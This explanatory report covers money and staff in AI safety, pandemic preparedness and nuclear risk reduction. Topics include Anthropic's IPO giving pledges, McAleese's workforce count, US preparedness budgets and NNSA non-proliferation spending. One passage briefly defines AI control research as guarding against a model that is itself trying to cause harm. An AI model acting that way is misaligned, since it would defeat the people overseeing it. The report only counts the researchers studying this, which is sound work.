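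A large, experienced funder can act quickly. Coefficient approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also has private information about how earlier grants turned out. But when one couple provides most of the money, a change in their wealth or interests could leave many organisations short of money at once, and a promising project that Coefficient's staff dislike has few other potential funders. Muehlhauser acknowledged that money from elsewhere is scarcer for grantees who want a wider mix of funders.

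AI safety lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund, which it financed, closed. The fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year, and some recipients had to return money.

### Pledges that rise and fall with AI shares

Much of the money that could reduce this dependence on Coefficient is tied up in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

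The largest potential source of money is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company matches each pledged share with up to three more. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, but the company's share prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force.

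All of this rises and falls with the share price. The table scales press estimates of the pledges to four prices.

| Anthropic share price | Founders' pledge, $ billion | Fund, staff pledges and company match, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade, 19 November) | 150 | 183 |
| $83.00 (offering price) | 112 | 136 |
| $75.61 (low on 24 November) | 102 | 124 |
| $91.88 (close on 4 December) | 124 | 151 |

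AI shares had already fallen sharply before Anthropic went public. A chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq index 17.9%. The giving pledge by Anthropic's founders still gained value over the autumn, rising from nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) to $112 billion with the public offering.

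The sell-off wiped out the gains from the first day of trading. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offering price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). At the low point, the founders' pledge was worth about a third less than at the first trade five days earlier. The shares have since recovered, rising 11% on 4 December alone to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

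Very little of this money can reach AI safety before the middle of 2027. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced a timetable either.

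It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety. The company's own large gifts so far have mostly gone to other causes: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

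Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even 5% of that would equal the total Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

Some organisations may not want money tied to AI companies. A group that audits Anthropic or campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies has a conflict of interest if its budget depends on Anthropic's share price. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they now donate the shares to a malaria charity by default, so that they have no financial stake in the policies they fund.

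### What the companies spend themselves

Zaremba wrote that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gave no sum. Outsiders can make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of safety researchers by the cost of each. Around 2023, this method gave about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate assumed that each researcher cost about twice their salary, which probably left out much of the computing power they used. The companies have grown so much since then that the estimate can't be used for 2026.

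The leading AI companies do not regularly publish the share of their computing power that they give to safety research. OpenAI made the clearest public commitment in 2023, when it pledged 20%. It disbanded the team doing the work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount.

Even a published safety budget could combine research with product safeguards. Research on why models deceive people, or how to detect it, produces knowledge that other companies can use. Safeguards include staff who investigate misuse and filters that block requests for help with weapons. These can also prevent severe harm, but their cost rises with the number of customers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models and adds a filter that makes each answer 1% more expensive. Its safety spending would rise by $100 million a year, even if it did no additional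 research.

Companies do announce their gifts to outsiders. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). That is $50 million a year, more than half of UK AISI's budget, although the computing may cost Nvidia less than that to provide. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also contribute to a fund of more than £27 million (about $36 million) for UK AISI's Alignment Project, but nobody has published how much each gave.

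The largest announcement is for cyberdefence rather than research into making AI systems safe. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The company is offering AI tools, training and technical help, which could limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks. Some of the $1 billion may be the value of OpenAI's own products.

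The companies could afford to spend far more on safety than philanthropists do. Manifund expects a total of $1.85 billion from all 13 funders in 2026, which is 2.3% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

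## How many people work on AI safety?

The most detailed count of the AI safety workforce found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) in September 2025. If the workforce kept growing at the rates measured in the same analysis, it would reach about 1,450 FTE by December 2026. Estimates that also include people outside dedicated AI safety organisations are as high as a few thousand.

### The count of September 2025

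*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), published on two online forums, counts about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical AI safety work and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese first listed organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The list has 70 technical and 49 non-technical entries, ranging from Google DeepMind to individual researchers. For each one, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTE. For organisations that also do other things, the guess was meant to cover only staff focused on AI safety. The technical guesses add up to 629 FTE, or 604 without three organisations that have closed.

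Some of these guesses are very rough. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons, originally appeared in the list twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two entries with a single entry of 30.

To measure growth, McAleese recorded when each organisation was founded and assumed it had always had as many staff as in 2025. Google DeepMind therefore adds 30 people to the total for every year since 2010, which McAleese agreed is probably too many for the early years. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals gives growth of 21% a year for technical staff. A straight line fits the totals for non-technical staff well, and McAleese put their growth at about 30% a year.

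Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals directly gives much faster growth: 26% a year for technical staff, 71% for non-technical staff and 40% for the two together. The fitted rates are probably too low because they overestimate how many people worked in the field early on. The direct comparison is probably too high because the 2025 list is more complete, so some of the people it adds were already working in the field in 2022. Google Scholar profiles also suggest fast growth in non-technical work. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, although people can choose that label without working on catastrophic risks.

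### What the count misses

Readers were surprised by how few people McAleese's list shows at the leading AI companies: 40 technical full-time equivalents (FTE) at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. McAleese included only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The total leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on safety, even though FTE is meant to capture part-time work. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

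According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, a later Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a rough estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's lists have only 105 people at these companies, including 20 in governance. Hiring in the six months between the two estimates may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably because Olson counted more kinds of jobs as safety work.

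McAleese's count also misses many academics who work on AI safety without using the label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre, objected that the count covers people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people doing AI safety work. The researcher also estimated that the centre had 18 technical FTE, not the 10 listed, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted that the total is only a proxy for the size of the field.

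Some entries are too high. The list counts 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical total also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly train or host researchers. These errors are small compared with the likely undercount. UK AISI alone now lists more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure for it.

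Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 analysis put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 analysis put it above 100. If each new count finds people who had already been in the field for years, the true total today might be 50–100% higher than the latest count, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTE. McAleese replied that the 2022 analysis had assumed each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. Dropping that assumption raises the early figures even if nobody new is found, so the revisions are weak evidence of how many people the latest count misses.

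### How the definition changes the total

| Estimate | Date | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | 2022 | 100 | Technical researchers in about ten groups |
| McAleese | 2022 | 400 | Technical and non-technical FTE |
| Hilton | January 2023 | 400 | People working directly on existential risk from AI |
| Hilton, wider total | January 2023 | 1,200 | The same, plus complementary roles |
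| McAleese | September 2025 | 1,100 | FTE at AI safety organisations |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | "A few thousand" | People working on major AI risks, whatever their employer |

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, multiplied about ten research groups by about ten people each. The charity's later estimate, by Hilton (2023) in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, was 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research. Hilton thought another 800 people worked in supporting roles, which would triple the total, but was "highly uncertain" about that number. Hilton explained in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* that neither figure covered people still training for the field.

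80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives the charity's current estimate, "a few thousand", but does not explain how the charity arrived at it. It says that 1,100 may be an undercount because McAleese included only organisations that call their work AI safety. The newer estimate also includes people who work on risks other than AI systems seeking power.

If "a few thousand" means 3,000, it exceeds McAleese's total by 1,900. Growth between September 2025 and early 2026 would explain about 100 of these people. Using Olson's figure for the companies would add about 270 to McAleese's total. If McAleese undercounted every university group as badly as the Berkeley centre, correcting that would add another 150. That leaves almost 1,400 people, nearly three-quarters of the gap, who must mostly work outside the listed organisations or on risks that McAleese did not cover. The choice between counting by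 employer and by subject of work therefore matters more than any error in the individual entries. If the true figure is closer to 2,000, the remainder falls to about 400.

Even 3,000 people is a small number for a global problem. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), 80,000 Hours compares that number with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. McAleese was less worried about the field's size, arguing that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem if they concentrate on it. McAleese's example was the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers according to ChatGPT. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

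### From 2025 to late 2026

If McAleese's growth rates held for the 15 months from September 2025 to December 2026, 600 technical FTE growing at 21% a year would become about 760, and 500 non-technical FTE growing at 30% a year would become about 690. The total would be roughly 1,450, but this is an extrapolation, and nobody has counted these people. At the 40% annual growth implied by the 2022 and 2025 totals, it would be almost 1,700.

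Actual growth could have been faster, since philanthropic commitments may have more than tripled in 2026, although hiring takes time. McAleese's earlier model also underestimated the 2025 total. It predicted 484 technical FTE, about 20% below the 604 that McAleese then found, though the longer list of organisations explains some of the difference.

Growth could also have slowed. One reader thought the 2025 points on McAleese's technical graphs looked like the top of an S-curve. McAleese attributed the flattening to the date of the analysis, which left out organisations founded after September. A count at the end of 2026 could settle this, but the newer estimates by Olson and 80,000 Hours can't show how much the field has grown because they don't list individual organisations.

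The AI safety field is growing, but perhaps more slowly than AI development. A reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable rises by 30–40% a year. If that number grows by 35% a year and the number of technical safety staff grows by 21%, the ratio of technical safety staff to developers falls by about 10% a year.

### Employers and kinds of work

The table below sorts McAleese's entries by type of employer. The published non-technical list adds up to 489 FTE, slightly less than the 500 in McAleese's summary.

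| Employer | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 254 | 316 | 570 | 52% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Companies | 163 | 20 | 183 | 17% |
| Governments and state-backed bodies | 51 | 100 | 151 | 14% |
| **Total** | **604** | **489** | **1,093** | **100%** |

Non-profits employ about half of the people on the lists, which makes the field unusually dependent on philanthropy. But McAleese's method counts non-profit staff most fully, because non-profits tend to call their work AI safety and name their staff online. Using Olson's figure of 373 for the four companies would raise the share of all companies to a third and lower that of non-profits to 42%. On the lists, start-ups account for 73 of the 163 technical FTE at companies, including 29 at Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

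McAleese also gave each organisation a category of work.

| Kind of work | FTE |
|---|---|
| General or mixed technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Other technical work | 110 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Other non-technical work | 26 |

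Each organisation gets only one category within each list, so the totals are approximate. For instance, all 40 technical staff at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other safety research. Half the people in evaluations work at UK AISI.

Only 21 people worked on AI security, and only 11 on AI control. AI control researchers look for ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Ten of the 11 worked at Redwood Research, which has since received its grant of more than $70 million, so AI control may already look quite different.

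### Safety teams at the leading companies

No leading AI company regularly publishes the size of its safety staff. The 373 safety staff Olson counted at OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. According to Mentat, OpenAI had roughly 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. It is unclear which jobs Olson counted, since safety staff could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, moderators who deal with misuse, and policy staff. OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026, so the share of employees working on safety would fall unless safety hiring kept pace.

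OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded a team that had about 20 people in 2023. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced plans to leave. The 2026 merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a head of research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

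In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both accounts agree that different senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

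Nobody appears to have lost a job in that change, so it probably had little effect on the number of FTEs. But mergers make safety staff harder to count. A researcher who moves into a product team may do the same work as before but no longer be counted by outsiders, or may keep a safety title while spending most of the week on the product.

OpenAI has also fired some safety researchers. It defended the firings in October by alleging a "breach of trust", while the researchers warned that the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

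## What is spent on pandemic preparedness, and who does the work?

Funders spend roughly $5 billion a year on programmes mainly meant to prepare for outbreaks. Adding related research, laboratories and military programmes brings the total to about $12 billion. A much broader measure, including routine vaccination and disease surveillance worldwide, exceeds $100 billion. About 6,000 people have jobs that are clearly in pandemic preparedness, but most of the people who would respond to a new disease usually do ordinary public health work.

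### The American budget lines

The United States accounts for more than three-quarters of the two smaller totals, partly because, unlike most countries, it gives preparedness its own budget lines. Two agencies in the US health department receive most of the money. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) buys medical defences, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases and supports state health departments.

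The 2026 amounts for ASPR below come from its final operating plan (2026), and the 2027 amounts come from its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The other rows come from CDC's budget table.

| Programme | 2026 appropriation, $ million | 2027 request, $ million | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (ASPR) | 1,050 | 760 | Late-stage development of vaccines, drugs and tests |
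| Project BioShield (ASPR) | 850 | 725 | Purchases of new products that have few other buyers |
| Strategic National Stockpile (ASPR) | 1,000 | 1,000 | Storage and replacement of drugs, vaccines and supplies |
| Pandemic influenza (ASPR) | 308 | 308 | Influenza vaccines, drugs and factory capacity |
| Health care readiness (ASPR) | 307 | 30 | Mostly grants that help hospitals prepare |
| Preparedness and response (CDC) | 883 | 489 | Mostly grants to state and local health departments |
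| Influenza planning (CDC) | 231 | 231 | Influenza surveillance and response planning |
| Global health protection (CDC) | 293 | 293 | Outbreak detection and response in other countries |
| Emerging and animal-borne infections (CDC) | 833 | 928 | Laboratories, tracking and work on drug resistance |

The first three programmes work in sequence. BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, pays companies for the late-stage development of products whose only likely buyer is often the government. Project BioShield then buys the successful ones, which gives companies a reason to keep making them, and the stockpile stores them for an emergency. By January 2026, US regulators had approved 109 products supported by BARDA.

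The budget request would cut BARDA's funding by $290 million, or 28%. A summary sheet from ASPR shows a larger cut of $396 million because it includes $106 million for salaries and expenses that the request would move to a central account.

Only part of this money is for pandemics. BARDA and BioShield cover 17 threats, including chemical weapons and radiation, and BARDA also develops treatments for burns from a nuclear explosion. In a five-year plan, ASPR (2026) attributed about 65% of its estimated funding need to emerging infectious diseases and to tools that work against several threats. That share is a rough guide to how much of the existing budget concerns outbreaks.

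A budget line's name can also mislead. The request would raise "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from about $2 million to $327 million, excluding salaries, but the increase would pay for a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines. The table omits this reserve because it would help in any supply crisis. The increase is also why ASPR's total budget would fall by only 10%, from $3,693 million to $3,337 million, while several of its outbreak programmes would lose far more.

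States and hospitals would bear most of the other cuts. CDC's main preparedness grants would fall from $735 million to $350 million. CDC says these grants go to 62 states, cities and territories for planning, training, equipment and exercises. ASPR's $240 million in hospital preparedness grants would end. But federal surveillance would grow, including a system CDC calls "Biothreat Radar", which would look for the genetic material of dangerous pathogens at ports of entry.

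Congress may reject these changes. For 2026, the president requested $2,826 million for ASPR and also proposed ending the hospital grants, but Congress kept the grants and gave the agency $3,693 million, more than either chamber had earlier proposed. The House Appropriations Committee sent its 2027 health bill, *H.R. 9260* (2026), to the full House in June, but Congress has not agreed on a final version.

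CDC's overall budget is a poor measure of preparedness spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) puts its core public health funding at $9.2 billion for 2026, but that also covers chronic disease, injuries and environmental health. The request of $5.5 billion for 2027 looks like a 41% cut, but much of the difference comes from moving programmes to other agencies. CDC's table, which adjusts for the moves, shows an 18% cut.

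Defence and research budgets are harder to divide. The Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme costs roughly $1.5 billion a year and pays for detectors, protective suits and drugs for troops. A separate programme spends roughly $200 million helping other countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main US funder of research on infections, has a budget of about $6.6 billion. Much of that goes to HIV and other existing diseases, so the middle total below includes an assumed $2 billion for biodefence and new infectious diseases.

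### Money outside the United States

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to outbreaks. Its 2024–2025 budget assigned about $1.2 billion, a quarter of its core funds, to protecting people from health emergencies. Its members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. The same share for emergencies would be about $500 million a year. The United States, once WHO's largest funder, has left the organization.

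The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for surveillance, laboratories and staff training in low- and middle-income countries. *Closing the Deal?*, a 2026 review by von Agris, Brown and colleagues, reports that the fund had awarded $885 million in grants, or about $300 million a year over the three years after its launch in 2022. The expert panel whose advice led to the fund had wanted it to raise $10 billion a year.

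The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. It sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, or $700 million a year. Donors pledged about $1.5 billion, or about $300 million a year, at a summit in March 2022.

The European Union's counterpart to ASPR, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, has about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, or roughly $1.1 billion a year. Individual European governments also spend money on preparedness through their own health agencies, as do China, Japan and other large countries, but few publish a separate figure for it.

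Health aid is the main source of preparedness money in the poorest countries. OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* estimates that external donors paid for more than 60% of it in 2022. An earlier OECD estimate, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025), was nearly 80%. Either share leaves these countries vulnerable to aid cuts, and the OECD projected that net health aid would fall by 6% in 2024 and by another 14–29% in 2025. Wealthy donor countries committed almost $15 billion in direct health aid in 2023, half of it from the United States. Most health aid pays for other things, such as HIV treatment and basic clinics, so counting all of it as preparedness spending would overstate the total.

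The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) describes the international system as a patchwork. This makes spending easy to double count, because the same dollar can pass from a government to the Pandemic Fund and then to WHO or a development bank.

### Biosecurity philanthropy

Private donors give roughly $150 million a year, although no public list covers them all. In 2022, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust each pledged $150 million to CEPI over five years, or $60 million a year combined. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has usually given tens of millions of dollars a year to biosecurity. The total includes an assumed $50 million from Coefficient, which may be too low for 2026 because it is expanding this work. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme would add about $33 million if a quarter of its $130 million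 in grants went to biosecurity.

Philanthropy therefore provides about 3% of the narrow total for pandemic preparedness. The field would survive the loss of any single donor, though a foundation can still make a difference in areas that governments neglect.

### How much the world needs

The best-known estimate of need is the World Health Organization and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022). It puts the cost of an adequate system at $31.1 billion a year, of which at least $10.5 billion would have to be new international money. Neither figure measures actual spending, and the $31.1 billion excludes what rich countries need at home.

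WHO and the World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries would need $26.4 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, and global and regional bodies another $4.7 billion. The largest part, $13.3 billion, is for surveillance and early warning. They started from two 2021 cost estimates, one for an expert panel advising the G20 group of large economies and one by the consultancy McKinsey, then removed lower-priority items and updated some prices.

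National health accounts did not identify preparedness spending, so to estimate the funding gap, WHO and the World Bank assumed that countries already spend 3% of their government health budgets on it. They also assumed that international funders should cover all the needs of low-income countries and up to 60% of those of lower-middle-income countries, while upper-middle-income countries could pay for themselves. After subtracting existing domestic spending, this left a gap of $7.0 billion within countries. Existing institutions could cover about a quarter of the needs at the global level, which left another $3.5 billion.

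The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If governments spend only 1% of their health budgets on preparedness, the gap within countries rises to $9.3 billion and the full gap to $12.8 billion. How much donors should pay is a political judgement, and a different judgement would change the gap without changing what countries need.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) kept the panel's 2021 target of $15 billion a year in international funding. It added that every country should spend at least 0.1–0.2% of GDP on preparedness and response, which comes to $110 billion to $220 billion a year worldwide, including the $15 billion. The panel also asked richer countries to put 0.5–1% of their defence budgets, or $12 billion to $25 billion, into biosecurity.

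The panel's target includes rich countries and covers response as well as preparedness, so these larger sums do not mean that the need has grown sevenfold since 2022. By this measure, the world spent just over $100 billion a year between 2016 and 2020, close to the bottom of the panel's range. The panel argues that this cannot have been enough, since most countries were unprepared for COVID-19.

The figure is far higher under an even wider definition. OECD researchers estimated that making its members' health systems resilient would have cost $627 billion on top of what they spent in 2019. About half of that would have paid for more health and care workers.

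American agencies also say they need far more than their budgets provide. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, they estimate that BARDA needs $13.7 billion for 2027 and $33.2 billion over three years. The article puts BARDA's 2026 funding at $1.8 billion, which matches the combined funding for BARDA and BioShield, excluding salaries. On the same basis, the president requested about $1.4 billion for 2027, about a tenth of the stated need.

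Von Agris and colleagues dispute the case for spending more. The Brownstone Institute, an American group that opposed COVID-19 restrictions, supported their research. They argue that recorded outbreaks have increased largely because genetic tests now identify diseases that doctors would once have missed, and that a forecast of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics depends on disasters from before modern medicine. Both points weaken the claim that the danger is rising. They have less bearing on the 2022 estimate of need, which is the cost of reaching a set standard of laboratories, surveillance and staff. If pandemics are rarer than the panel believes, meeting that standard would cost the same but provide less protection.

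Von Agris and colleagues also describe the $31.1 billion as a funding gap, but it is the total need, which is three times the shortfall.

### Funding after an emergency

Preparedness funding tends to rise after a disaster and then shrink. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, US spending on civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to several billion. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield over ten years. CDC's preparedness grants to states fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $735 million in 2026, a drop of more than half after inflation. The hospital grants have fallen from a peak of about $515 million to $240 million.

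Between 2013 and 2019, spending on preparedness in OECD countries grew slightly more slowly than health spending as a whole. COVID-19 then pushed preparedness spending up quickly. The G20 panel puts world spending on preparedness and response at $113 billion in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022. Average spending across OECD countries fell from nearly $140 a head in 2021 to $101 in 2023.

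Spending in the peak years includes the cost of fighting COVID-19. Even in 2023, $5.8 billion of the $12.5 billion that CDC committed in grants was for COVID-19. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in remaining pandemic grants, some of which paid for laboratories and staff that states also used against other diseases.

Some of the new money outlasted the emergency. CDC's core funding stayed between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly flat since. But $8 billion in 2021 would be worth more than $9 billion today, so the increase has done little more than keep up with inflation. Each new product in the stockpile adds to the cost of storage and replacement, and ASPR acknowledges that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with what it is supposed to hold.

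### The workforce

ASPR has 950 FTE, including 179 in a disaster medical service that also responds to hurricanes and works at large public events. BARDA has 268, or one for every $3.9 million in its 2026 budget. Most of the people who develop and make its products work for companies under contract and do not appear in any government headcount.

State and local preparedness staff are probably more numerous. If half of CDC's $735 million in grants pays for staff at $120,000 each, the grants support about 3,000 FTE. WHO had about 9,400 employees at the start of 2025 and planned to cut more than 2,300 posts by mid-2026. If a quarter of the remaining staff work on emergencies, matching the share of the budget spent on them, that would be about 1,750 people. Adding ASPR's staff outside the disaster service and a few hundred people at CEPI brings the identifiable workforce to roughly 6,000 FTE.

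This leaves out CDC, which had around 13,000 employees before large cuts in 2025. Many of them investigate outbreaks, but the agency's work is mixed. Under a government shutdown plan from HHS, the US health department, CDC would continue urgent outbreak responses but stop advising health departments on preventing overdoses, HIV and diabetes. More than 200,000 people work in American state and local health departments, and most have similarly mixed duties.

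Combining preparedness with routine work keeps staff in practice. The OECD puts the chance of a COVID-like pandemic starting in any year at 2–3%, and laboratory staff who waited decades for one would lose their skills. Technicians who test for seasonal influenza keep the machines working and know how to use them when a new virus appears. Nurses who trace the contacts of tuberculosis patients can do the same in an epidemic. Counting only dedicated staff therefore understates how many people could respond, but counting everyone would overstate preparedness, because health departments would do the routine work anyway.

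Volunteers can distort the count even more. The Medical Reserve Corps has more than 260,000 volunteers and a budget of $6 million, which the president's request would eliminate. Including the volunteers would multiply the headcount more than fortyfold, although most do other jobs until there is an emergency.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad total

The narrow total below covers programmes that mainly prepare for outbreaks, and includes 65% of the funding for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile. The middle total includes all funding for those three, plus research, defence, the European authority and CDC's work on new infections. Both totals use 2026 appropriations for the United States and annual averages or estimates for most other rows. Foundation gifts to CEPI appear only under philanthropy.

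| Source of spending | Narrow, $ million a year | Middle, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, BioShield and stockpile | 1,885 | 2,900 |
| ASPR pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 |
| US hospital preparedness | 240 | 307 |
| CDC preparedness and response | 883 | 883 |
| CDC influenza planning and global health protection | 525 | 525 |
| CDC emerging and animal-borne infections | 0 | 833 |
| US research on biodefence and new infections | 0 | 2,000 |
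| US defence programmes | 0 | 1,700 |
| EU preparedness authority | 0 | 1,100 |
| WHO emergencies work | 500 | 500 |
| Pandemic Fund | 300 | 300 |
| CEPI, excluding foundation gifts | 240 | 240 |
| Biosecurity philanthropy | 150 | 150 |
| **Total** | **5,031** | **11,746** |

The middle total is the best figure for comparisons with other fields, though it is probably too low because it omits the domestic programmes of every country except the United States. Its figures for research and defence are approximate.

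The broad total is at least $110 billion a year, using the accounting method behind OECD's *Smart spending to combat global health threats*, which includes some immunisation programmes, disease surveillance and national laboratories. By this method, the OECD puts US spending at $279 a head in 2023, or more than $90 billion, about ten times the US spending counted in the middle total. The world figure for 2016, $113 billion, is a better guide to a normal year than the COVID-19 peak, but nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

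Congress could soon lower the two smaller totals. Adopting the president's request for 2027 in full would cut the narrow total by about $900 million, or 18%.

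## What is spent on reducing nuclear risk, and who does the work?

Governments and donors spend roughly $2.8 billion a year on work that clearly aims to reduce nuclear risk, about a quarter of the middle total for pandemic preparedness. The United States provides most of the money, and about 7,000 people do the work. Adding the cost of the US nuclear arsenal, which supporters of deterrence credit with preventing nuclear war, would raise the total to about $90 billion.

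### The American programmes

The largest funder of nuclear risk reduction is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that builds and maintains the country's warheads. It also tries to stop others from getting nuclear weapons and the materials for them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the agency's 2027 request at $32.8 billion. Weapons account for $27.4 billion, and non-proliferation and emergency response for $2.39 billion, or 7%. Most of the rest pays for the Navy's reactors. The request would increase weapons funding by $7.1 billion, about three times the non-proliferation budget.

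The amounts below come from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the detailed request.

| Programme | 2026 appropriation, $ million | 2027 request, $ million | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material management and minimisation | 328 | 266 | Removes or dilutes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium |
| Global material security | 525 | 391 | Protects nuclear and radioactive material and detects smuggling |
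| Non-proliferation and arms control | 212 | 214 | Export controls, support for inspections, treaty verification |
| Research and development | 809 | 819 | Ways to detect weapons programmes and nuclear explosions |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | 686 | Teams that find and disable devices and respond to accidents |
| Construction, pensions and adjustments | -38 | 14 | Includes $49 million left over from earlier years, used in 2026 |
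| **Total** | **2,367** | **2,390** | |

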